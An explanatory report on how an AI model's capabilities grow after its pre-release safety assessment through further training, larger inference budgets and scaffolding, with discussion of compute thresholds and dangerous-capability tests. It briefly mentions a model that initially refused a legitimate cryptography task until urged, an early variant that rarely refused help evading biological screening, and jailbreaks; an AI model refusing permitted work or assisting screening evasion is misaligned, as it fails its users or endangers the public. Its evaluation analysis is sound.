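# Capability gains after an AI model's assessment: more inference compute, further training and new tools

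## How AI models are built, assessed and changed after release

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Before releasing a new model, the leading developers test whether it could help somebody do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or giving advice on a biological weapon. Laws in the European Union and several US states require some developers to carry out or report such assessments, and use the amount of computing power spent on training to determine which models are covered. But a model's abilities can rise after release if its developer trains it further, users pay for more computing power on each task, or engineers connect it to better software.

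### From pre-training to release

Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, divides a model's path into three stages: pre-training, post-training and deployment.

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest training run. The developer gives the model a very large amount of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and has it predict each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction that would have improved them. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction.

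Post-training means all training after pre-training. It includes fine-tuning, a shorter run on selected examples such as questions with good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Reinforcement learning works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Post-training used to take much less computing power than pre-training, but this can no longer be assumed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put the computing power for fine-tuning at around 1% of that for pre-training, with 14% as the highest figure they knew of apart from one small robotics model. A year later, Ord cited a report that the developer xAI had used roughly as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it built Grok 4.

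In deployment, the developer offers the model to others through a chat window, a programming interface or a download. The weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model again, but inference compute varies. This is the computing power that each use of the model consumes, and developers often measure it in tokens per task. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers uses far more than one that replies at once.

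### What an assessment before release covers

The assessment that matters for release usually comes late in post-training, when the developer has a version it hopes to launch. In a recent case, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a sibling model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026 and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. Much of the card concerns dangerous capabilities, with separate groups of tests for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to do AI research). The tests help OpenAI decide whether the model has reached a capability level that the company defined beforehand, either "High" or the more serious "Critical". The card also covers safeguards and threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse the model and how. Its predecessor from September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has further chapters on jailbreaks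 (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), deception of users, and tests by outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

A capability test measures whether a model can do a dangerous task, while a safeguard test measures whether the released product will do it for someone who asks. SecureBio, an outside group that examined the model for biological risks, describes both kinds of test in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI gave the group several variants of one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights). One variant had no biological safeguards, another lacked only the classifiers that screen for biological misuse, and others had all the safeguards that customers would get. The variant without safeguards is useful for measuring capability because a model that refuses a question scores as badly as one that cannot answer it. SecureBio found no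 distinct jump in biological capability over earlier models. However, an early variant without the classifiers rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening, and OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. SecureBio first got access on 26 October and completed its final report 18 days later, on 13 November. The model was released four days after that.

The developer then decides how to rate the model. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both new models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but rated only Astra High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's policy ties safeguards to these ratings, so a result that changes a rating also changes the safeguards the company must put in place.

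An assessment covers less than the model's name suggests, because testers run one version of the weights with a certain amount of inference compute and a certain set of tools. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The two percentages would be hard to compare without the times, and neither shows how well either model would do with ten hours per task or with different tools.

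### Updates and new surroundings

OpenAI followed its GPT-6 Astra card of 3 September with four more safety reports in under eleven weeks. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covered an October update to two other models in the same family. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra, and *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for the life sciences, appeared later that month. The fourth report was the GPT-6.2 card. Outsiders can tell little from version numbers about how much the weights differ between releases.

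When developers merge the weights of several models, or train one model on the outputs of another (distillation), it becomes hard to see where one model stops and the next begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this difficulty by treating whatever the developer does downstream of a single large pre-training run, before or after release, as development of the same model.

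Other changes require no further training, so the model's weights stay the same. Engineers surround a model with scaffolding, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps so that it can act as an agent. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also updated the scaffolding of Codex, its coding agent, so that the model could use a computer faster. The makers of Devin, a rival coding agent, built the same model into their own scaffolding on launch day. So at least two systems with different software around the same model were in use almost from the start.

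Users also use models in new fields. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) mentions researchers who connected a model to robotic hardware for synthesising chemicals.

### Why regulators count training compute

Thousands of AI models exist, but few could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe. Lawmakers therefore wanted an easy way to identify those few, and they chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A training-compute threshold is the amount above which a rule applies to a model.

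Two thresholds for training compute are the most common. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, and treats it as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise. Several US states chose 10^26 FLOP, ten times as much. California did so in September 2025, in a law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York uses the same figure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois joined them in July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

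For large models of the common "dense" type, in which every weight takes part in processing every token, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (in practice, the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each weight and each token, the computer needs about two operations to make the prediction and about four more to work out how the weight should change. The European Commission gives the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

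6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is less than a hundredth of the European threshold. A model with a hundred times the parameters and ten times the text would come to 7.5 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold but below the American one. Developers can also calculate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts either method, with an error of up to 30%.

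The main attraction of training compute as a measure is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. The developer has to plan a large run and reserve chips for it, so it already knows P and D, at least roughly. The Commission therefore expects an estimate before the large pre-training run begins. Heim and Koessler add that training compute is easy to calculate, that a company renting out chips can verify it without seeing the developer's secrets, and that it rises with cost, which keeps small firms out of scope. They estimated in 2024 that the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. California's legislature seems to have wanted similar advantages. It told the state's Department of Technology, when recommending updates to the definitions, to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple that determination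 is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

Training compute is linked to danger through scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall in a fairly regular way as training compute grows. Lower error has tended to go with higher ability on practical tasks, and more able models can do more harm if misused. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that each of these links is imperfect and call training compute a very crude proxy for risk. They defend it only as an initial filter for selecting models for closer examination, with the choice of safeguards depending on the results of that examination. The Commission also calls the measure imperfect but considers it the most suitable one available at present.

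How well a compute threshold selects models depends on where it is set, and more models pass a fixed threshold as the industry advances. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold within months. Only a handful had passed 10^26 by July, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's note *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

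### Expressing later gains in training compute

If training compute is used as a measure of capability, other improvements can be expressed in the same unit. Davidson and colleagues did this with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match a given improvement.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and it scores 40% on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. With a web browser, the same model scores 55%. Larger models of the same family need 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute to reach 55% without a browser. The browser's compute-equivalent gain is the second amount of training compute divided by the first, which is 5. On this benchmark, the model with the browser performs like models above the European threshold, though its own training compute is still well below it.

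The gain of 5 from a browser comes from one benchmark and one family of models. Extra pre-training tends to help with nearly everything, while a browser helps with looking things up, so the browser does not make the model as good all round as five times the training would. Davidson and colleagues took scores from other researchers' papers rather than running experiments. They could often establish only a lower bound, from cases where an enhanced model beat a bigger one without the enhancement. They have little confidence in any single estimate but more in their overall finding that most of the techniques they examined were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute.

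### Three sources of a higher later score

A model might fail a test of hacking skill in March, and a model sold under the same name might pass it in September. The developer may have trained the model further, changing its weights. Or the weights may be the same, but users now allow it fifty times as many tokens per task, or new scaffolding lets it run programs and correct its own errors. The model may also have had the ability in March, but the testers failed to draw it out. Trying to get the best performance from a model is called elicitation, and it can fall short for ordinary reasons, such as a badly worded prompt, a tool that kept crashing or a time limit that cut the model off.

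A tester who has kept the March weights can partly distinguish these causes. If the old weights still fail under September's conditions while the new ones pass, further training is the likely cause. If the old weights also pass, the cause is either a change in surroundings or poor elicitation. The line between those two is blurred and depends on what the March testers could reasonably have tried. Scaffolding invented in July is a change in surroundings, but scaffolding that any competent engineer could have used in February suggests that the test was weak. The distinction matters for policy because better testing before release can fix poor elicitation, but testers can only guess at tools that do not exist yet.

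Heim and Koessler want testers to apply fine-tuning and other enhancements during the original assessment, so that it captures as much of the model's potential as possible. They consider it impractical to reassess every enhanced version, and suggest doing so periodically and whenever a version amounts to a new model family. Davidson and colleagues raise the idea of a safety buffer, under which protective measures start somewhat below the level of capability that looks hazardous. Neither suggestion settles how often to reassess or how large the buffer should be. Those choices depend on how much an existing model can gain after its assessment, by which route and how quickly. Without some estimate of these gains, lawmakers and companies cannot tell when an assessment is out of date or which events should require a new one.

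## How more computing power at the time of use raises capability

The quickest way to improve an unchanged model's performance is to use more inference compute on each task. A model performs about two operations per weight for each token, so one that uses 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, whether the token is trivial or important. To apply more compute to a hard problem, the user therefore has to let the model produce more tokens. The model can use them for one long line of reasoning, many separate attempts, or a search that checks the work along the way.

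### Longer reasoning

A model that answers immediately can use only the computation it performs while generating its first few tokens. If it writes out intermediate steps, each step becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next. It can calculate a sum and use the result later, or notice a contradiction and go back. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, a "reasoning" model announced in September 2024, to work this way. Ord reproduces an OpenAI chart in which o1's score on a difficult mathematics benchmark rose with more reinforcement learning and, separately, with more inference compute.

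*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites a compute-equivalent gain of 10 for reasoning models on certain science and mathematics benchmarks. That figure combines the effects of training the models to reason and letting them use more tokens.

A longer run also lets an agent take more actions. An agent attacking a test network can run a command, read the error message, correct the command and carry on. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, can limit how long a run lasts. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used a technique called compaction to get past this limit. Once the text of a run passed 130,000 tokens, their software replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model, and the run continued.

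### Repeated attempts

Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a different attempt each time. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, that is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table gives the result for other values.

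| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a task, a tester who runs it once or twice will usually record a failure, but someone who pays for a few hundred attempts can expect at least one success. But the formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt at a given task. An average of 1% over many tasks could also mean that the model always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the others, in which case repetition adds nothing.

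The formula also gives only the chance that at least one answer is right. If one answer in a hundred is right and the user cannot tell which, picking at random brings the user back to a 1% chance of being right. Taking the most common answer does not help either when the right one is rare. Repeated attempts are useful when success is easy to recognise, as when a program passes its tests or a stolen password opens an account. They are much less useful for a treatment plan that nobody can judge for months. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that a persistent gap between producing a correct solution and picking it out limits what AI agents gain from parallel attempts.

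McFadyen and colleagues tested how much it helps a model to know whether its answer is right. They let models submit repeated answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines. When the models were told after each submission whether it was right, the further attempts raised the share of questions solved by 25.2 percentage points. Without that feedback, they raised it by 9.3 points. Even the lower figure is generous, because it counts a question as solved if any submission was right, including one that the model later abandoned.

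The same researchers compared one long run with ten shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, they raised it only from 63% to 65%, and they overtook the single run only when the total approached 10 million tokens. A short run at a hard mathematics problem may end before producing anything worth checking. The scoring again counts a success if any of the ten runs was right, so users need a way to check the answers to get these gains.

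Computer intruders can often tell whether an attempt worked, because a system either lets them in or does not. On a live network, though, a failed attempt may set off an alarm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that its simulated networks carry no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. Success rates over many attempts on these networks may therefore overstate what an attacker could do against defenders who are watching.

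### Search with a checker

A search can build on good partial work that would be lost if the model made separate attempts. The model proposes several next steps, a checker scores them, and the software continues from the most promising one, returning to an earlier point if that path fails. The checker may be a test program, a second model or the same model in another role.

If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. A 63% chance of at least one success then takes roughly 1,000 attempts, or 10,000 steps. If a perfect checker judges each step before the model moves on, the model needs two tries per step on average, or about 20 in all. A good checker can therefore help more than a large amount of extra compute, though few real tasks allow such clean checking.

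Board games come close to this ideal. Ord describes AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search algorithm calls the network thousands of times to look ahead before each move. With search, the final version reached an Elo rating of about 5,185, compared with 3,055 for the same network playing its first choice. A gap of 400 Elo points means the stronger player is favoured by about ten to one, so the gain of 2,130 points took the network from the level of a human professional to beyond any human challenger. However, Go has exact rules and a definite winner, which tasks such as writing a business plan lack.

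### What inference compute is worth in training compute

In 2023, before OpenAI released o1, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI made an influential early estimate of how much training compute can be replaced by inference compute. According to Ord's summary, increasing inference compute tenfold improved performance as much as increasing pre-training compute 3 to 10 times, and the gains often levelled off after a few orders of magnitude. In Ruiloba Portilla's summary, saving one order of magnitude of training compute took one to two orders of magnitude of inference compute. The two versions agree, because a factor of 3 is about half an order of magnitude.

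Ruiloba Portilla tested this on newer models during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The analysis combined public benchmark results from the firm Artificial Analysis, which records how many tokens each model produced, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by training compute, split each group by the number of tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each subgroup. This gave one curve of score against tokens for each level of training compute.

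On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level, the curve for models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached a score of 70% at 111,300 tokens for the whole test. The curve for models trained with a tenth as much compute reached it at 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla calls the difference 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. The two token counts give a smaller one:

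1,600,000 / 111,300 ≈ 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computing power, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If a developer splits a tenfold increase in training compute evenly between more weights and more text, the model grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The smaller model would then use about a third as much compute per token, so generating 14.4 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times the inference compute. Developers do not all split their compute evenly, so 4.5 is only an illustration, but it suggests that the true exchange rate could be well below the one measured in tokens.

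A larger problem is that each curve joins the best results of different models. The models that used 1.6 million tokens may have been newer than those that used 100,000, or had more reinforcement learning. The factor of 14 therefore describes the range of models on the market, and a user who gave one model 14 times as many tokens might see a larger or smaller gain than the curves show.

Ruiloba Portilla also made a cleaner comparison, between two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Each can run at low or high reasoning effort, which changes the number of tokens but not the weights. The larger model, with about nine times the training compute, scored higher at every setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much as the smaller one from each tenfold increase in tokens. On another benchmark, tau2-bench, the smaller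 model gained more. Because two models from one developer differ this much, no single exchange rate between training compute and tokens can hold for every task.

### Could a 10^24 model match a 10^27 one?

In a much larger example from Ord, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below the European and American thresholds, might use 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, which is above both. Four orders of magnitude of inference compute would replace three of training compute, or about 1.33 for each one. The table compares this ratio with the other estimates.

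| Source of the rate | Orders of magnitude of inference compute per order of training compute | Extra inference compute needed to go from 10^24 to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 1 to 2 | 1,000 to 1,000,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 1.4 | about 16,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 1.16 | about 3,000 times |
| Ord's example | 1.33 | 10,000 times |

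Ord's rate is therefore unremarkable, and the disagreement is over how far it holds. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores level off beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period. If that is true in general, the amount of training compute limits the score a model can reach, however much inference compute it uses, and Ruiloba Portilla concludes that Ord's worry is somewhat weaker than it looks. Ord accepts that plateaus are common and that getting past them takes substantial research and engineering, but expects companies to keep finding ways to use more compute before scores level off. OpenAI's o3, for instance, could make use of 10,000 times more compute than the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

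Neither argument is decisive. o3 and o1-mini are different models, so the factor of 10,000 does not show what either could do with 10,000 times its usual budget. Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate comes from a single tenfold reduction, from 10^25 to 10^24, but the example needs three. Benchmark scores may also level off partly because they cannot exceed 100%. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts, and it shows that the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally grown over time.

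### One model at several budgets

Better evidence comes from running the same model on the same tasks with different token limits. AISI has done this most thoroughly for hacking. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests, run with the security company Irregular, in which models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token limit, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from higher limits than models released around November 2025.

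At the 50-million-token limit, these runs cost only about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular suggests judging such attacks by their cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. If a $10 run succeeds one time in twenty, a success costs $200 on average. The cost per success is high at very small token limits because almost no attempts work, and it rises again at very large ones because the model keeps using tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong.

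A tight token limit can hide an ability completely. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described six tasks that would each take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. It solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. AISI had kept the limit so that it could compare new models with old ones, and said that this understated what the new ones could do.

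AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, shows how much a low token limit can understate a model's capability. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The number of tokens a task requires rises roughly in step with the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most in a test for dangerous capabilities.

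AISI's simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts during the April tests, and was still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens.

The gains vary more outside hacking. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, starting from the budgets testers typically use.

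| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

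The gains in software were small partly because the starting token budgets were already large. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, but a tester with a limit of 7 million would already have seen most of that gain. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely moved even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, and little where feedback is weak or absent. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

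McFadyen and colleagues also recorded how the failed runs ended, which helps to explain the plateaus. On FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, the great majority stopped because the model had begun to repeat essentially the same answer, with tokens left in the budget. On TerminalBench, more than a third of failed runs used up the whole budget. Some of those could have succeeded with a larger budget, but extra tokens do little for a model that keeps repeating its answer.

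*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving across the whole range, but beyond a certain point each tenfold increase brought a smaller gain than the one before. Performance was measured with an Elo rating that compares a system with itself at other budgets. On this scale, keeping the best of many independent attempts gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in attempts, because a side with ten times as many attempts as the other has ten-to-one odds of holding the best one. Once extending a single run gains less than that, additional tokens help more in a new attempt. This point differed between systems and tasks, and McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tend to keep benefiting from a single run for longer.

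On suitable tasks, present systems keep improving over about three of the four orders of magnitude of compute in Ord's example, although more and more slowly. That makes the example plausible for work such as hacking and programming, but unlikely for the clinical questions in HealthBench. More compute does not remove the need for a good model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both Astra models broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

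### A $100,000 budget

Tests before release involve hundreds of tasks, each repeated several times, so testers can rarely spend as much on one task as a user with a single goal can. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes what Mythos Preview achieved with about $100,000 of computing at customer prices. That is 10,000 times the average cost of one of AISI's 50-million-token runs, though the number of tokens will have differed by less if Mythos Preview costs more per token.

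The target was HAWK, a digital signature scheme under consideration as a US standard because it was meant to resist quantum computers. Experts had examined it for two years. In about 60 hours, Mythos Preview found and verified an attack that halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the attack cuts the estimated work of recovering a key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Recovering larger keys is still impractical, and no product used the scheme.

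All the methods described above played a part. Several copies of the model worked side by side, reading the literature, reasoning and running experiments. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and made it work. The model then wrote code that tested the attack from beginning to end. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack extends well-known tools without fundamentally new mathematics. A large compute budget can make this kind of persistent search through known ideas possible.

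The researcher who ran the project had no special expertise in this branch of cryptography and gave mainly organisational advice. But this is a single success with some human help, and it does not show how much a budget of $1,000 or $10,000 would have achieved. Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview on 7 April. AISI had received a newer checkpoint in the meantime, so the weights may not have been exactly those used in the April tests.

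Anthropic also reported that the same model found an improved attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, a result that was hard to check. The model initially refused to attempt the problem on the grounds that no improvement was possible, and a researcher had to urge it on. It eventually produced a billion tokens of output and took about a week to develop the idea. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct because, unlike the attack on HAWK, it cannot be run in practice.

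### Falling prices

Few people will spend $100,000 on one problem, but the same work may soon cost much less. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has been falling 13-fold a year, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. A shorter account, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives the example of GPQA Diamond. A score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question with a reasoning model OpenAI released in January 2025, and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. At 13-fold a year, work that costs $100,000 today would cost about $600 in two years, if the trend also applied to cryptography, which is not among the five benchmarks.

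That trend tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date, which is usually a new model. The price of using an existing model falls far more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) separated the two effects using more than 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers. Prices for the same model fell by 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. The adjusted decline is still well below Epoch AI's figure, partly because Zhu measures the whole market and Epoch AI only the cheapest option. Zhu's index also depends on the choice of benchmarks, and it shifted by 0.49 log points a year when those whose questions may have leaked into training data were excluded.

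Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use was growing faster than the price per token was dropping. Buyers had in effect spent the savings from cheaper tokens on more inference compute.

For a model whose weights do not change, the relevant fall in price is 10% a year. A user who waits a year can afford about a tenth more tokens for the same money, which is roughly a seventh of one doubling and would make little difference on AISI's curves. On the day of release, the same user could raise the budget from $10 to $1,000 per task and buy a hundred times as many tokens, or between six and seven doublings.

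## How tools and scaffolding raise the results of an unchanged model

Scaffolding can let a model run programs, look up facts and keep a record of its earlier attempts. Without these abilities, a model gains little from extra tokens. Scaffolding can raise a score as much as a large increase in inference compute, sometimes while using fewer tokens.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only reads and produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers write a program that sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor. The model replies with an action, for instance a command that lists the files in a folder. The program carries out the command and adds the output to the text the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on tokens or time.

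Engineers call this simple version ReAct. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI agents work on their own, also uses a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe (METR, 2026). Before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals. The program then carries out the highest-rated one. Other scaffolds add memory, for example by keeping notes in a file or using compaction.

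OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a case in which giving a model more memory raised its scores. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, gave every model the same plain scaffolding. This software discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but had to interpret the game afresh at each move.

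OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and had the software summarise old material instead of dropping it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, the model completed all six levels. It had no new tools, so the gain came from memory. OpenAI did not report how much each of the two changes contributed.

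ARC Prize later tried both kinds of scaffolding with a newer model on games outside the public set. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard software at the highest reasoning effort. With better memory, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", and the whole test cost slightly less. The model did not reach that score with the standard software at any effort setting.

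Adding checks can also make a failed task succeed, though it usually costs more. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described asking Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making simple video games. Working alone, the model produced a plausible editor, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The engineer then had one copy of the model write a detailed plan, a second build the program, and a third click through the result and report faults. This time the game was playable, but the work cost more than 20 times as much. Some of the improvement must have come from the extra inference compute.

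### The first systematic estimate

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic estimate of what such techniques are worth. They sorted them into five types:

- tools, such as a calculator or web browser
- prompting, which means changing the instructions or adding solved examples
- scaffolding
- solution choice, in which the system produces several answers and selects one
- data, which means producing better examples for fine-tuning.

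Prompting and scaffolding usually don't change a model's weights. Most of the tool techniques in the survey involved a little fine-tuning, so the survey also covers models whose weights were changed.

The compute-equivalent gain puts all five on one scale. Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. Davidson and colleagues put the training compute at 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP for Toolformer and 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3, so the tools were worth at least:

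(3.1 × 10^23) / (1.5 × 10^22) ≈ 21

In translation the gain was about 1, meaning no improvement, even though Toolformer had a translation tool.

Davidson and colleagues found that some of the techniques they surveyed improved results as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, for a one-time cost below 1% of the original training cost. The cost of using the techniques varied much more. With an agent scaffold called LATS, GPT-3.5 beat a simply prompted GPT-4 on a programming test. This gain was equivalent to more than 10 times the training compute, but LATS used about 80 times the inference compute. The researchers could not estimate the gain for some agents because no model could attempt the task without tools or scaffolding.

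Gains measured on different tasks can't simply be multiplied. The survey estimates that adding a web browser is equivalent to over 13 times the training compute on a question-answering benchmark, and that adding a program that rates 100 candidate solutions is equivalent to over 26 times on school mathematics. A system with both would not match a model trained with 338 times the compute, because the browser does little for the mathematics and the rating program was trained only on mathematical solutions. Even on the same task, two techniques may correct the same mistakes. One team fine-tuned a model on carefully cleaned scientific text and then added majority voting. Voting raised the estimated gain from over 67 to over 2,000 on mathematics benchmarks, but only from about 5 to over 6 on other science benchmarks.

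### METR's experiment with GPT-4

The survey drew on papers that reported successful techniques, often tested on tasks that suited them. In March 2024, METR instead applied one improvement after another to a single model and measured each on the same 195 tasks, which included repairing a server, building a simple website, making rough numerical estimates and answering difficult science questions with web access. METR wanted to know how large a safety margin evaluators should leave for later improvements.

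METR put different versions of GPT-4 into a basic agent that could run commands and Python programs. The version with only pre-training succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and OpenAI's June 2023 release, which had further training, succeeded on 30%. METR then kept that release and improved the agent around it, with better prompts and tools for browsing and editing files. In the most advanced agent, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. This agent succeeded on 38% of the tasks.

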